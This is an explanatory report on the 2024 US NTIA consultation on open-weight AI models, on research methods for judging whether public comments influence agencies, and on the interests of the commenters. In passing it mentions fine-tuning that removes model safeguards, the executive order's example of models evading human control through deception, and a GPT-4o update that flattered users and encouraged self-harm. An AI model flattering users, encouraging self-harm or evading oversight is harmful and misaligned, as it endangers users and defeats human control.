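# Who shaped the United States policy record on open foundation model weights

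## The 2024 consultation on open model weights

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the United States Department of Commerce, asked the public whether the federal government should limit the release of powerful artificial intelligence models that anyone can download and run. It received 332 comments from companies, academics, advocacy groups and private individuals. In July 2024 it advised President Joe Biden to monitor such models but not to restrict them for now. Both the comments and the advice are public, so readers can examine how far the commenters shaped what the agency told the President.

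### Model weights and what publication changes

An AI model's weights are the very long series of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, a program runs the model on large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. When it opened the consultation, NTIA (2024) described weights as "distillations of knowledge within AI models" and pointed out that a person who has them does not need to train the model from scratch.

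A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access to the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. The model behind ChatGPT worked this way in 2024. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Meta, Google, Mistral and Stability AI had all released open-weight models before the consultation began.

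NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, identifies three consequences of publishing a model's weights. The first is that anyone can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it briefly on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model. A user can fine-tune a model to handle a neglected language, or to drop the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, for instance with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can screen its inputs and outputs.

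Release is also irreversible. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who already have copies can keep sharing them, and Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not similarly withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when the paper was written.

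When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer cannot see what they do with it. This may suit a hospital or bank that wants to keep its records on its own systems, but it may also suit someone planning a fraud.

Openness comes in degrees. A developer can publish weights but withhold the training data, give the weights only to vetted researchers, widen access in stages, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce. In *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor of international affairs who studied the consultation, describes Meta's Llama 1 and 2 as an intermediate case because Meta provided the weights, the model code and a user guide but no full description of the data. The government asked mainly about the weights, whatever else a developer published with them.

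The stakes depend partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2024 NTIA expected the abilities of leading closed models to appear in open ones "within months or years". By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the lag at less than a year.

Marginal risk, a term used throughout the debate, is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology, such as search engines, already pose. If someone could get a recipe for poison just as easily from a closed chatbot or a library, an open model that supplies it adds no marginal risk. NTIA based its analysis on a three-part test of marginal risk.

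### What the President asked for

NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes concern broadband access and the radio spectrum. It could advise on open-weight models but had no power to regulate them. This advisory role came from Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and a later order revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a note in title 15 of the U.S. Code.

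Section 4.6 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), starts from the premise that publishing weights can bring both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks". It then sets two tasks for the Secretary of Commerce, who was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State:

- to seek the views of the private sector, academia, civil society and others on the risks of open weights (in particular fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards), on their benefits for research, and on voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both;
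- to send the President a report, "based on input from" that consultation, with policy and regulatory recommendations.

Biden allowed 270 days for the two together. NTIA could therefore recommend regulation, but section 4.6 gave nobody the authority to impose it.

The section covers only "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models that are trained on broad data, can be used in a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" (here, weights). They must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these conditions counts even if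 its developer has added safeguards. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

The size threshold is harder to defend. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit, and that better designs and training methods were letting small models match older, larger ones. In effect, the order sorted models by size as well as by danger, although size was becoming a worse guide to danger every year. NTIA partly worked around this. For example, it invited comments on models outside the definition, and it argued in the report that capable biological design tools (software for designing organisms or DNA sequences) deserved attention at any scale. Still, its advice formally covered a narrower range of models than people were downloading.

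### The questions, the dates and the answer

NTIA announced the consultation on 21 February 2024 and published its notice in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February. Commenters had thirty days, until 27 March, to write to the consultation's public file, docket NTIA-2023-0009.

The notice contains nine numbered questions. With their lettered and numbered sub-questions they come to 52 items, and many of the items hold several questions each. NTIA wanted to know:

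1. how to define "open" and "widely available";
2. how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed ones;
3. what benefits open weights bring;
4. whether publishing other components, alongside the weights, changes the picture;
5. what technical safeguards and tests exist;
6. what legal and business issues arise;
7. which voluntary, domestic and international mechanisms could manage the risks;
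8. how to make decisions that will survive rapid technical change;
9. what it had failed to ask.

Some of the sub-questions would have required substantial research to answer, such as how much time passes between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs as well, and whether the amount of computation used in training would remain a useful measure of risk. Elsewhere, the order had set 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the threshold for reporting to the government. The central policy question, what part the government should play in "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights", was item (d) under question seven.

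NTIA did not require commenters to answer every question, and Aaronson found that most concentrated on one or two. The total of 332 comments is therefore a poor measure of how many people addressed any particular point, and it is not a count of votes for or against restriction.

The agency announced that total on 5 April in a short notice, *NTIA Receives More Than 300 Comments on Open Weight AI Models* (2024). The 270-day period ended on 26 July. That day the White House (2024) listed the report as prepared and said it would be released soon, and NTIA published it on 30 July.

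NTIA concluded that the evidence available at the time was insufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks and stay ready to act if those risks grow, including by restricting access if necessary.

News coverage was less guarded. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) reported that the White House was "coming out in favor of" open-source AI and saw no need for restrictions "right now". This describes the practical result reasonably well, since developers could keep publishing weights as before, but it makes less clear how much NTIA left undecided.

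### Why this was not rulemaking

Commenters in NTIA's consultation had a quite different legal position from commenters in notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure agencies use to make binding regulations. From the outside, the consultation looked like a rulemaking because it had a notice in the Federal Register, a thirty-day comment period and a page on Regulations.gov, all of which are typical of one.

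An agency making a rule first publishes the proposed rule's terms or subject, usually with a draft text. It then takes comments, which it must review, and it must respond to the "significant" ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the final rule to include a statement of its "basis and purpose". People whom the rule harms can generally go to court, and a court can throw the rule out if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step, according to the Congressional Research Service's updated overview (July 2026). A well-argued comment therefore has some force even when the agency dislikes it, because ignoring a serious objection puts the rule at risk.

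None of this applied to NTIA's request for comment, which was a published call for views. In February 2024 NTIA asked questions without proposing anything, and it first took a position in the finished report. It also had no obligation to reply to commenters. Biden had instructed the Department of Commerce to base its report on the input it received, but only the President could hold the department to that instruction, because section 13(c) of his order states that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government.

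The courts, too, would almost certainly have declined to intervene. The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which concerned the closing of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. The challengers alleged that a federal commission had held closed meetings with the Navy and kept information out of the public record before it recommended the closure to the President. The Court refused to review the recommendation because the Administrative Procedure Act allows review only of final agency action, and it held that such reports are "more like a tentative recommendation than a final and binding determination". It relied on an earlier case about a census report that the Secretary of Commerce sends to the President. NTIA's report also went from the Department of Commerce to the President and was not binding. If anything, the case for review was weaker than in *Dalton*,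 where Congress had set the procedure by statute.

### What is missing for anyone looking for influence

For a regulation, a researcher can compare the proposed and final rules, see which commenters asked for the changes, and read the agency's explanation. The 2024 consultation has no draft to compare with the final text and no set of replies to comments.

The remaining method, comparing the comments with the report, can show only uptake, meaning that a commenter's request, argument or source appears in the agency's final document. It cannot show influence, meaning that the agency would have decided or written something else without the comment. For example, NTIA's report credits open models with bringing "less resourced actors" into AI research and development. NTIA had already written in its February notice, before any comments arrived, that open models could foster growth among "less resourced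 actors", so a company that pressed this point in March could be wrong to take the report's sentence as its own success.

The notice is thus a partial substitute for the missing draft, since it records some of what NTIA believed at the start. But it gives no sign of which way the agency leaned on the main question, whether to restrict open weights. NTIA recommended no immediate restriction, and none was already in force, so the published report would look much the same whether the comments led the agency to drop a restriction it had been considering or it had never seriously considered one.

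NTIA wrote that its findings rested "in large part on this feedback", but that feedback included two public events and other meetings as well as the written comments, so the statement does not establish how much the comments mattered. Aaronson complains that NTIA never responded to the people who wrote in and that its report contains no details about the public response. Her second complaint is slightly overstated, since NTIA did report that commenters "generally agreed" with its use of marginal risk, although one such remark is hardly an account of 332 submissions. The lack of replies is also weak evidence that officials ignored the comments, because they had no duty to answer and could have been persuaded by a comment without mentioning it.

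## How researchers test whether comments change agency decisions

Political scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly in binding rules, where they can compare a draft with the final text. Yackee (2018) points out in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, a review of the field, that federal law gives the public a right to take part in rulemaking but no right to influence it. An agency can read every comment and change nothing, so researchers must look for influence in the outcomes. NTIA's consultation had no draft, which rules out some of their methods and makes the weaknesses of the others more serious.

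### Comparing the proposed rule with the final one

Researchers usually read the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule, and check whether the text changed as commenters wanted. Marissa Golden did this for eleven rules in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) and found little sign of undue business influence. Yackee's review lists her among the scholars who hold that agencies rarely make major changes after publishing a proposal.

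In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, while non-business commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

To measure influence, Golden treated each rule as a case and judged whether the agency had changed its proposal and whom the changes favoured. The Yackees instead looked across many rules for a statistical relationship between what each kind of commenter wanted and how the final text changed. In a related study by Susan Yackee, described in her review, human coders read 40 rules from four agencies and almost 1,500 comments. They recorded the overall change between draft and final text and how far each agency had granted the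 main changes that commenters requested. She found that the rules tended to move in the direction the comments favoured.

The difference in method may explain much of the disagreement. Agencies may seldom rewrite a proposal but make small adjustments, somewhat more of them in favour of business. If so, someone who reads eleven rules closely will see modest concessions to several parties and no domination by anyone, while a statistical analysis of 30 rules may detect the advantage to business, and both findings would be correct. The two samples also covered different rules, and both are tiny. Yackee quotes an estimate that federal agencies issued 3,410 new rules in 2015 alone.

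In the Yackees' sample, businesses filed more than 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups filed 6 per cent, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. With so few comments from public interest groups, the Yackees could easily have missed any influence those groups had, so their finding about non-business commenters needs to be read with particular care.

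Comparing draft and final text also misses influence a group had before the draft appeared, no matter how much data researchers collect. A group that has already persuaded the agency has little left to ask for, so it will look as if it had no influence.

### Lobbying that the comments do not show

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) tried to cover the whole life of a rule. They studied a complete set of 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited industrial emissions of toxic air pollutants. They used the index of each docket to record who had contacted the agency and when. They also recorded the significant changes to each proposal and what happened after the rule was final. They concluded that interest groups took part unequally at important but obscure stages, including the period before the proposal, and that this imbalance affected the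 substance of the rules.

A docket index lists only recorded contacts, so the true number of meetings and calls was probably higher. A count of contacts also doesn't measure their effect. Regulators often need technical information that only the regulated companies have, so frequent contact with industry could be lobbying, fact-finding or both.

Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012) examines private conversations between lobbyists and officials before an agency proposes a rule ("ex parte" means off the public record). Many departments restrict such conversations once they have published a proposed rule, but no similar restriction applies beforehand. Yackee studied 133 interested parties across 19 rules at seven transport agencies, using a telephone survey and government documents, with interviews of 15 officials as background. She found that private contacts sometimes influenced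 what agencies proposed, even after she accounted for written comments and other public participation. She also found suggestive evidence that these contacts helped to get unwanted rules withdrawn.

The main weakness is that lobbyists may misjudge or exaggerate what their own phone calls achieved. Still, the study is unusually relevant to NTIA because all 19 rules began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the agency writes a preamble and a list of questions before drafting a rule. These notices are the closest parallel in this literature to NTIA's request for comment. An earlier study by Keith Naughton, Yackee and others examined 36 Department of Transportation rules that began the same way. It found that early written comments also mattered, because they appeared to shape the proposals and stop some unwanted ones.

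If this applies to NTIA, its commenters wrote at a stage when an agency is relatively open to persuasion. But the parallel is imperfect, because the transport agencies were preparing rules they had the power to issue, while NTIA was preparing advice. Lobbying that blocks a proposal is also especially hard to detect from documents, because the proposal is never published.

Interest groups can also influence rules late in the process, when the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Executive Office of the President, reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. Simon Haeder and Yackee compared the texts that agencies sent to OIRA with the final rules. Where interest groups had lobbied during the review, the content changed by 18 per cent on average between 2005 and 2011, and more lobbying went with more change. They used plagiarism-detecting software, according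 to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. Such software can measure how much a text changed, but someone has to read the changes to find out whom they helped. Contentious rules are also likely to attract both lobbyists and White House editing, so the two could occur together without one causing the other.

### Campaigns and coalitions

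Some groups send an agency a long comment from their lawyers, while others also organise thousands of form letters from supporters. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a chapter on public pressure campaigns, tests whether the letters help.

Judge-Lord began with 44,774 rulemaking dockets from 2005 to 2020, which hold over 58 million comments. He took a random sample of 31 rules that had drawn a mass campaign and added 45 on which the same organisations had commented without a campaign. He grouped commenters into coalitions and asked whether each coalition got what it wanted. Previous researchers had compared an agency's treatment of form letters with its treatment of technical comments, but he thought this was a mistake because the same organisations send both.

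His team scored how closely the changes between the draft and final rule matched each organisation's requests. A score of 2 meant the agency had done most of what the organisation asked, and −2 meant the rule had moved decidedly the other way. Requests to leave a provision alone counted too.

In one of his examples, a coalition of 15 environmental organisations mobilised about 944,000 comments on the proposal for a 2015 rule about which waters the Clean Water Act protects. The EPA kept the protections that the coalition wanted and added some, but did not alter the exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems, so the coalition scored 1 on his scale. In another example, on an earlier air pollution rule, three environmental groups ran no campaign, faced a coalition of 129 opponents and also scored 1.

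Across the full sample, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and members were more likely to get involved when there was a campaign. But members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Public pressure does sometimes seem to work through Congress. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told Judge-Lord that the flood of support for the "Do Not Call" rule on telemarketing had "scared off" legislators the industry was relying on.

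Judge-Lord calls his measure "lobbying success" and says that it does not identify a causal effect. On average, organisations' comments scored zero, but those with a mass campaign scored about −0.75. Groups may organise campaigns when they are already losing or want to recruit members, so the lower score does not show that campaigns backfire. In his *Conclusion*, he warns that the choice to launch a campaign and the chance of winning are too closely linked for firm conclusions about direct effects.

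In another chapter, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, he tracks environmental justice through 25,000 draft and final documents from 40 agencies. Agencies were more likely to address the subject when commenters had raised it. Getting an agency to discuss a subject is a weaker success than getting it to change a policy, but it may be the more relevant one for an advisory report, which consists largely of discussion.

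The make-up of a coalition may matter more than its size. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. An agency may well take agreement among unlikely allies as a sign that a request is reasonable. But diverse coalitions may form mainly around requests that are already reasonable, in which case the agency might have made the same decision without the coalition.

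A similar doubt applies to studies of groups that hire former agency officials as lobbyists. Researchers can measure how much of each group's suggested language appears in final rules and compare groups with and without such lobbyists. If the groups with them do better, the lobbyists may have persuaded their old colleagues, or they may have known what those colleagues were already going to write.

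### Citations and borrowed wording

Software now lets researchers analyse far more comments than they could read. In *Participatory Inequality*, Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) analysed over 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, and identified lobbying by over 6,000 organisations. Collections of this size make it practical to track which comments an agency cites and which phrases it borrows.

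*Comments that Count* (2026) applies citation tracking to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Letters from public companies were more likely than others to be cited in the SEC's final rules on corporate governance and to precede material changes in the direction the companies wanted. This was especially true when the companies argued for positions that favoured their managers. Citation and change together are better evidence of influence than either alone.

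When an agency cites a comment but doesn't change the rule, the citation may mean very little. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which studies the evidence that commenters submit to AI consultations, describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

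Love's figure concerns only the binding text. An agency could leave that text unchanged and still improve its explanation or drop a weak argument because of a comment. The remaining third of citations came with a change to the text, but the comment may not have caused it.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled a data set of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to split the comments into separate claims and the rules into separate provisions, and to link each claim with the provisions it concerned. They then sampled 1,000 linked cases, compared the comment with the proposed and final text, and had a model sort the cases into four groups:

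- direct uptake (13.8 per cent), where the final rule contains specific phrasing from the comment that was absent from the proposal;
- responsive (15.8 per cent), where the final rule addresses the commenter's concern in the agency's own language;
- topical only (35.0 per cent), where the comment and the rule share a topic but nothing suggests influence;
- opposed (35.4 per cent), where the agency rejected the suggestion.

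Agencies borrowed more from comments when they added a provision after the proposal stage (26 per cent direct uptake) than when they modified an existing one (10.8 per cent). When an agency agreed with a comment in its reply, the comment's wording appeared in the rule 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent when it disagreed. NTIA published no such replies.

These percentages are shares of cases that the software had already linked, so they do not mean that agencies copy from one comment in seven. They also depend on a model's judgement. However, a human checker who did not know the model's labels confirmed 80 per cent of the direct uptakes and found borrowed wording in most of the other cases too, so if anything the model missed some borrowing.

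Direct uptake can also occur when the agency rejects the commenter's main argument. In one of the strongest cases in the sample, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed restricting flights in an area called R-2511. A commenter objected that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be more suitable. The agency created the permanent restricted area anyway, but limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter may have prompted the limit, which would be a partial success. But the figure may also have come from someone involved in planning the area and reached the commenter and the agency separately.

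The data set contains no links between comments to NTIA and the provisions of final rules. Even with such links, Spangher and colleagues' method would miss most of what matters in the 2024 report, because it tracks provisions that require, permit or forbid something and leaves out an agency's reasoning.

### Why a match is weak evidence of influence

Almost all of these methods depend on a match between what a commenter wrote and what the agency did, but the two can easily match even if the comment had no influence.

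One possibility is that the agency already agreed, as NTIA did about the benefits of open models for "less resourced actors".

Commenters may also anticipate what the agency will do. They read the notice, may know the officials, and have reason to spend their time on requests that could succeed. Judge-Lord discusses a formal model by Brian Libgober in which an agency gives each group's wishes a fixed weight when it chooses a policy. If everyone knows the weights, only groups that expect to win a change will comment, and every rule that attracts comments will change. Real rules often attract comments and stay the same, so commenters must be less well informed than this. But to the extent that they make requests they expect to succeed, their success rate overstates their influence.

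Finally, the commenter and the agency may have drawn on the same outside source. If both read a prominent paper on the risks of open models, they may well repeat its terms and conclusions without either learning from the other.

The way to weigh a match is to ask how much more likely it would be if the comment had influenced the agency than if it had not. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

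P(match | influence) / P(match | no influence)

The numerator is the probability of a match if the comment made a difference, and the denominator is the probability of a match if it did not. A ratio of 1 means that the match is no evidence either way. Multiplying the prior odds of influence by the ratio gives the updated odds.

When a commenter asks an agency not to restrict something that nobody currently restricts, the agency's agreement is weak evidence that the comment influenced it. The following numbers are invented for illustration. If the comment persuaded the agency, the agency would recommend no restriction with a probability of, say, 0.95. If the comment made no difference, the agency would still probably recommend no restriction, say with probability 0.80, because this is the cautious course and requires no new law. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who initially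 thought influence 20 per cent likely should raise that estimate only to 23 per cent after seeing the agency recommend no restriction.

Now suppose the commenter also proposed an unusual definition that appears nowhere else, and the agency printed it. An agency persuaded by the comment might well have paraphrased the definition, so the probability of an exact match given influence is perhaps only 0.30. But the probability of the same words appearing independently is very small, say 0.01. The ratio of the two probabilities is 30, so this match alone would raise the same starting belief from 20 to 88 per cent.

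| Invented example | P(result if influence) | P(result if no influence) | Ratio | Belief in influence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency grants a common request | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Agency refuses that request | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Agency prints an unusual definition | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |
| Agency does not print it | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 15% |

Researchers learn much more about a comment's influence when an agency refuses a common request than when it grants one. With distinctive wording, they learn much more when the agency uses it than when it doesn't, because an agency can take an idea without copying the sentence.

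Nobody knows these probabilities in a real case, so the calculation cannot settle whether a comment changed the decision. It does draw attention to the denominator, which people who celebrate or complain about lobbying tend to forget. If ten companies make the same request and the agency grants it, that counts as one match, so multiplying 1.2 by itself ten times to get a ratio of about 6 would overstate the evidence. The figure of 0.01 applies only to a phrase that the researcher picked in advance. Anyone who searches 332 comments for whatever resembles the final report will probably find something by chance.

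An experiment would avoid most of these problems, but agencies do not choose at random which comments to ignore. Yackee ran an experiment within a survey and found that people who take part in rulemaking believe agencies respond more to business than to ordinary citizens. Her experiment measured perceptions of influence, and she writes that research on influence itself has relied on observational data, which has made it difficult to draw firm conclusions about causes.

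### Agreement is not capture

According to Tran and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a rule's agreement with one group's preferences does not by itself establish that the group has captured the agency. Critics of an agency often infer that industry has captured it when its decisions match what industry wanted.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers policy toward its own interest and away from the public's. A match between what an industry requested and what an agency decided shows that the policy suits the industry, but not that the industry caused it or that the public is worse off. Suppose a large AI developer, a university and a civil liberties group all ask an agency not to restrict open models, and it agrees. The developer may profit, but the outcome alone gives no reason to credit the developer over the other two, and the decision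 may be good policy.

Proof that a company influenced a decision would not show that it had captured the agency, since the company might have corrected the agency's technical error and so improved the decision for everyone. Yackee draws this distinction in her work on 36 Department of Transportation rules, where businesses took part at high rates and appeared to influence some of the rules but did not dominate. She suggests that state and local governments may have helped prevent capture by giving officials other information.

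On the other hand, a failure to find matches would not rule out capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, co-author of the study of air pollution rules, has described "information capture", in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage through the volume and complexity of what they submit. An industry could also influence which questions an agency thinks worth asking. To show capture, a researcher therefore needs evidence of how the industry acted and an argument about what the public interest required, and people who disagree about open models will disagree about what the public interest required.

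### Four tests for a consultation without a draft

Parts of these methods still work when the only documents are a notice, a set of comments and a final report.

The simplest test is to compare what commenters requested with what the report recommended. It makes sense to follow Judge-Lord and start with the requests, including requests to change nothing, because a researcher who starts with the report will notice only the requests that succeeded. The test provides the strongest evidence when commenters wanted incompatible things or asked for something specific and unusual, such as an office with particular duties, and very little when inaction would satisfy the request. Refused requests deserve as much attention as granted ones, because a group that lost on most of its requests is unlikely to have written the policy.

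A second test is to look up every comment that the report cites and record what the agency used it for: a fact, an argument that it adopted, an example of a common opinion, or a view that it rejected. Judge-Lord warns that just counting mentions treats explicit rejections as successes and gives credit for whatever the agency chose to discuss. Love's explanation, that agencies cite comments to protect themselves in court, applies much less to NTIA, because the courts would almost certainly have declined to review its report. A citation in that report is therefore somewhat better evidence that the comment was useful. But an agency may also cite comments to show that it consulted widely, and the absence of a citation proves little because NTIA did not have to answer anyone.

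The third test, potentially the strongest, is whether the agency's report shares distinctive wording or sources with a comment. Before comparing comments with one another, Judge-Lord removed every ten-word phrase that also appeared in the proposed rule. A researcher here should do the same with phrases from the agency's notice, and also remove stock phrases from the wider debate. Shared sources are stronger evidence when they are obscure. If a report and a comment both cite a famous paper, their writers have probably just read the same literature. That explanation is much less likely for a little-known working paper that only one commenter submitted, although the paper's authors may have sent it to the agency themselves.

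Timing can rule out some explanations that the other tests leave open. If an idea is missing from the agency's notice and earlier statements, appears in a comment and then appears in the report, the comment could have been the source, but so could anything else that happened in those months, including meetings, new research and instructions from the White House. Timing is more conclusive when it shows that a comment was not the source. A passage that NTIA had already published in February 2024 cannot have come from a comment filed in March, although it may have come from a conversation with the same commenter in January.

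## Who filed comments and what evidence they supplied

About three-quarters of the comments in NTIA's docket came from private individuals. Aaronson and her researchers listed all the commenters, removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 326 comments by how the commenters described themselves in the comment or on their websites.

| Type of commenter | Comments | Share of all 326 | Share of the 85 not from individuals |
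|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 73.9% | – |
| Firms | 30 | 9.2% | 35.3% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutions | 25 | 7.7% | 29.4% |
| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Other | 4 | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Government | 0 | 0% | 0% |

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), which compares AI consultations in three countries, gives the same figures and adds the row for government.

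Firms and their associations filed 12 per cent of all the comments, but 46 per cent of those not from individuals. The second figure probably better reflects what NTIA's staff had to study closely. Meta (2024) sent at least 47 pages and addressed NTIA's nine questions in order, while several individuals sent tweets, artwork or remarks too vague to answer any of them.

The docket contains little information about the individuals who commented. Some called themselves artists, systems engineers, high school teachers or employees of AI companies. Four wrote from outside the United States. Another 81, a third of the individuals, withheld their names, although some gave initials or a profession. Many of the anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, but nobody can tell whether they were hobbyists, developers with a commercial interest or employees of a company that had also filed. According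 to Aaronson and Moreno, Colombia's government handled this better in its own AI consultation. Its form asked people about their sector, expertise, relevant experience, sex, ethnicity and any disability.

### Why three totals are in circulation

NTIA announced in April 2024 that it had received 332 comments. Aaronson counted 326 after removing duplicates, but she does not report how many duplicates she found, so they may not explain the whole difference.

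The figure of 362 comes from *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* (request for comment), published by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software. The initiative does not explain the number. It may be a typing error, since it differs from NTIA's by one digit, or it could include submissions that NTIA received but did not publish. Australia's government, for example, received 510 submissions to a 2023 consultation on responsible AI and published 447, because some were confidential.

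Individuals filed most of the comments whichever total is used. Even if the true total were 362 and all 36 comments missing from Aaronson's count came from organisations, individuals would still have filed two-thirds of the total. This section uses her figure because she is the only one who sorted the comments by type.

### One interest can count once or several times

A larger problem is that the number of comments is a poor measure of how many interests were represented. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a trade body with about 375 member companies, more than any count of the comments in the docket, but its *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) counts as one comment. Many of those companies may have had no view on model weights, so counting the comment 375 times would be just as wrong.

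Other interests appear more than once. Microsoft (2024) and its subsidiary GitHub (2024) both filed comments. Meta and IBM each filed, as did the AI Alliance, which they launched together. Large technology companies also often belong to several trade associations, so NTIA may have heard from the same company directly and through two or three other organizations.

Some non-profits also made their case more than once. The Mozilla Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, drafted a joint letter in favour of openness to Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, which several civil society organisations signed. All the signatories appear as one in a count of letters, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) and the Open Source Initiative, another signatory, each filed a separate comment. According to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA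 on widely available AI models* (2024), it had also joined a listening session with NTIA staff in February.

The counts show who submitted comments, but they are weak evidence of how many separate interests stood behind each position. Grouping commenters into coalitions, as Judge-Lord did for binding rules, would solve much of this problem, but nobody has published such a grouping for this docket. It would also require some awkward decisions. For instance, GitHub's interests overlap with Microsoft's, but GitHub also has to keep millions of open-source programmers happy.

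### What the organisations had at stake

The companies that publish or host open models had the most obvious reason to fear restrictions. Stability AI was best known for its open image generators, so a limit on publishing weights would have affected its core business. Hugging Face (2024) runs a platform where developers share models, and a limit would have left it with fewer models to host. Databricks, a data and cloud software company, and the EleutherAI Institute, a non-profit research group, also build open models.

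Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could have survived a restriction, but open release brought it unpaid labour. It told NTIA that outside developers had reported dozens of bugs, improvements and feature requests since the release of Llama 2, and that these had led to changes in the next generation of models. Meta also wanted developers around the world to build on American models, which in practice would often mean its own. Its main interest, however, was in deciding for itself what to release. It had shared the weights of Audiobox, a tool that can imitate voices, with only a small group of researchers, and it opposed any requirement to share training data.

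OpenAI sold access to closed models, and free alternatives put pressure on its prices, so a restriction on open weights would have helped it commercially, at least in the short run. Yet in the comment Aaronson quotes, OpenAI said it believed in "the promise of the open-source AI ecosystem" and pointed out that it had published the weights of CLIP and Whisper, which process images and speech. It added that keeping other models closed had allowed it to deal with risks it discovered after release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had start-ups to protect, told NTIA to be wary of such claims from companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". Both firms had a financial reason for their statements, which doesn't make either of them wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

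Google had both open and closed models. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but customers could also run Llama 2 on its Azure cloud service, so it stood to earn money from either kind. Intel sells chips that can run both. Uber commented as a company that uses AI models, and Y Combinator as an investor in start-ups that build on them. These firms had less to fear from limits on open weights in particular than from rules that would make AI more expensive to build or use.

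The trade associations spoke for members with conflicting interests. Besides the software association with 375 members, they included the US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, which represents software companies. Such an association has good reason to avoid choosing between open and closed models and to focus on keeping regulation light for both. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, said that its safety working group included developers of both open and closed models and that the market had room for both.

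Academic researchers had a professional stake because they need weights to examine how a model works internally, which a closed model's API generally does not allow. The most prominent academic comment came from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, who asked the government to base its policy on marginal risk. Researchers at the same universities had just published a paper on how to measure that risk, so their reputations also stood to benefit if the government adopted their framework.

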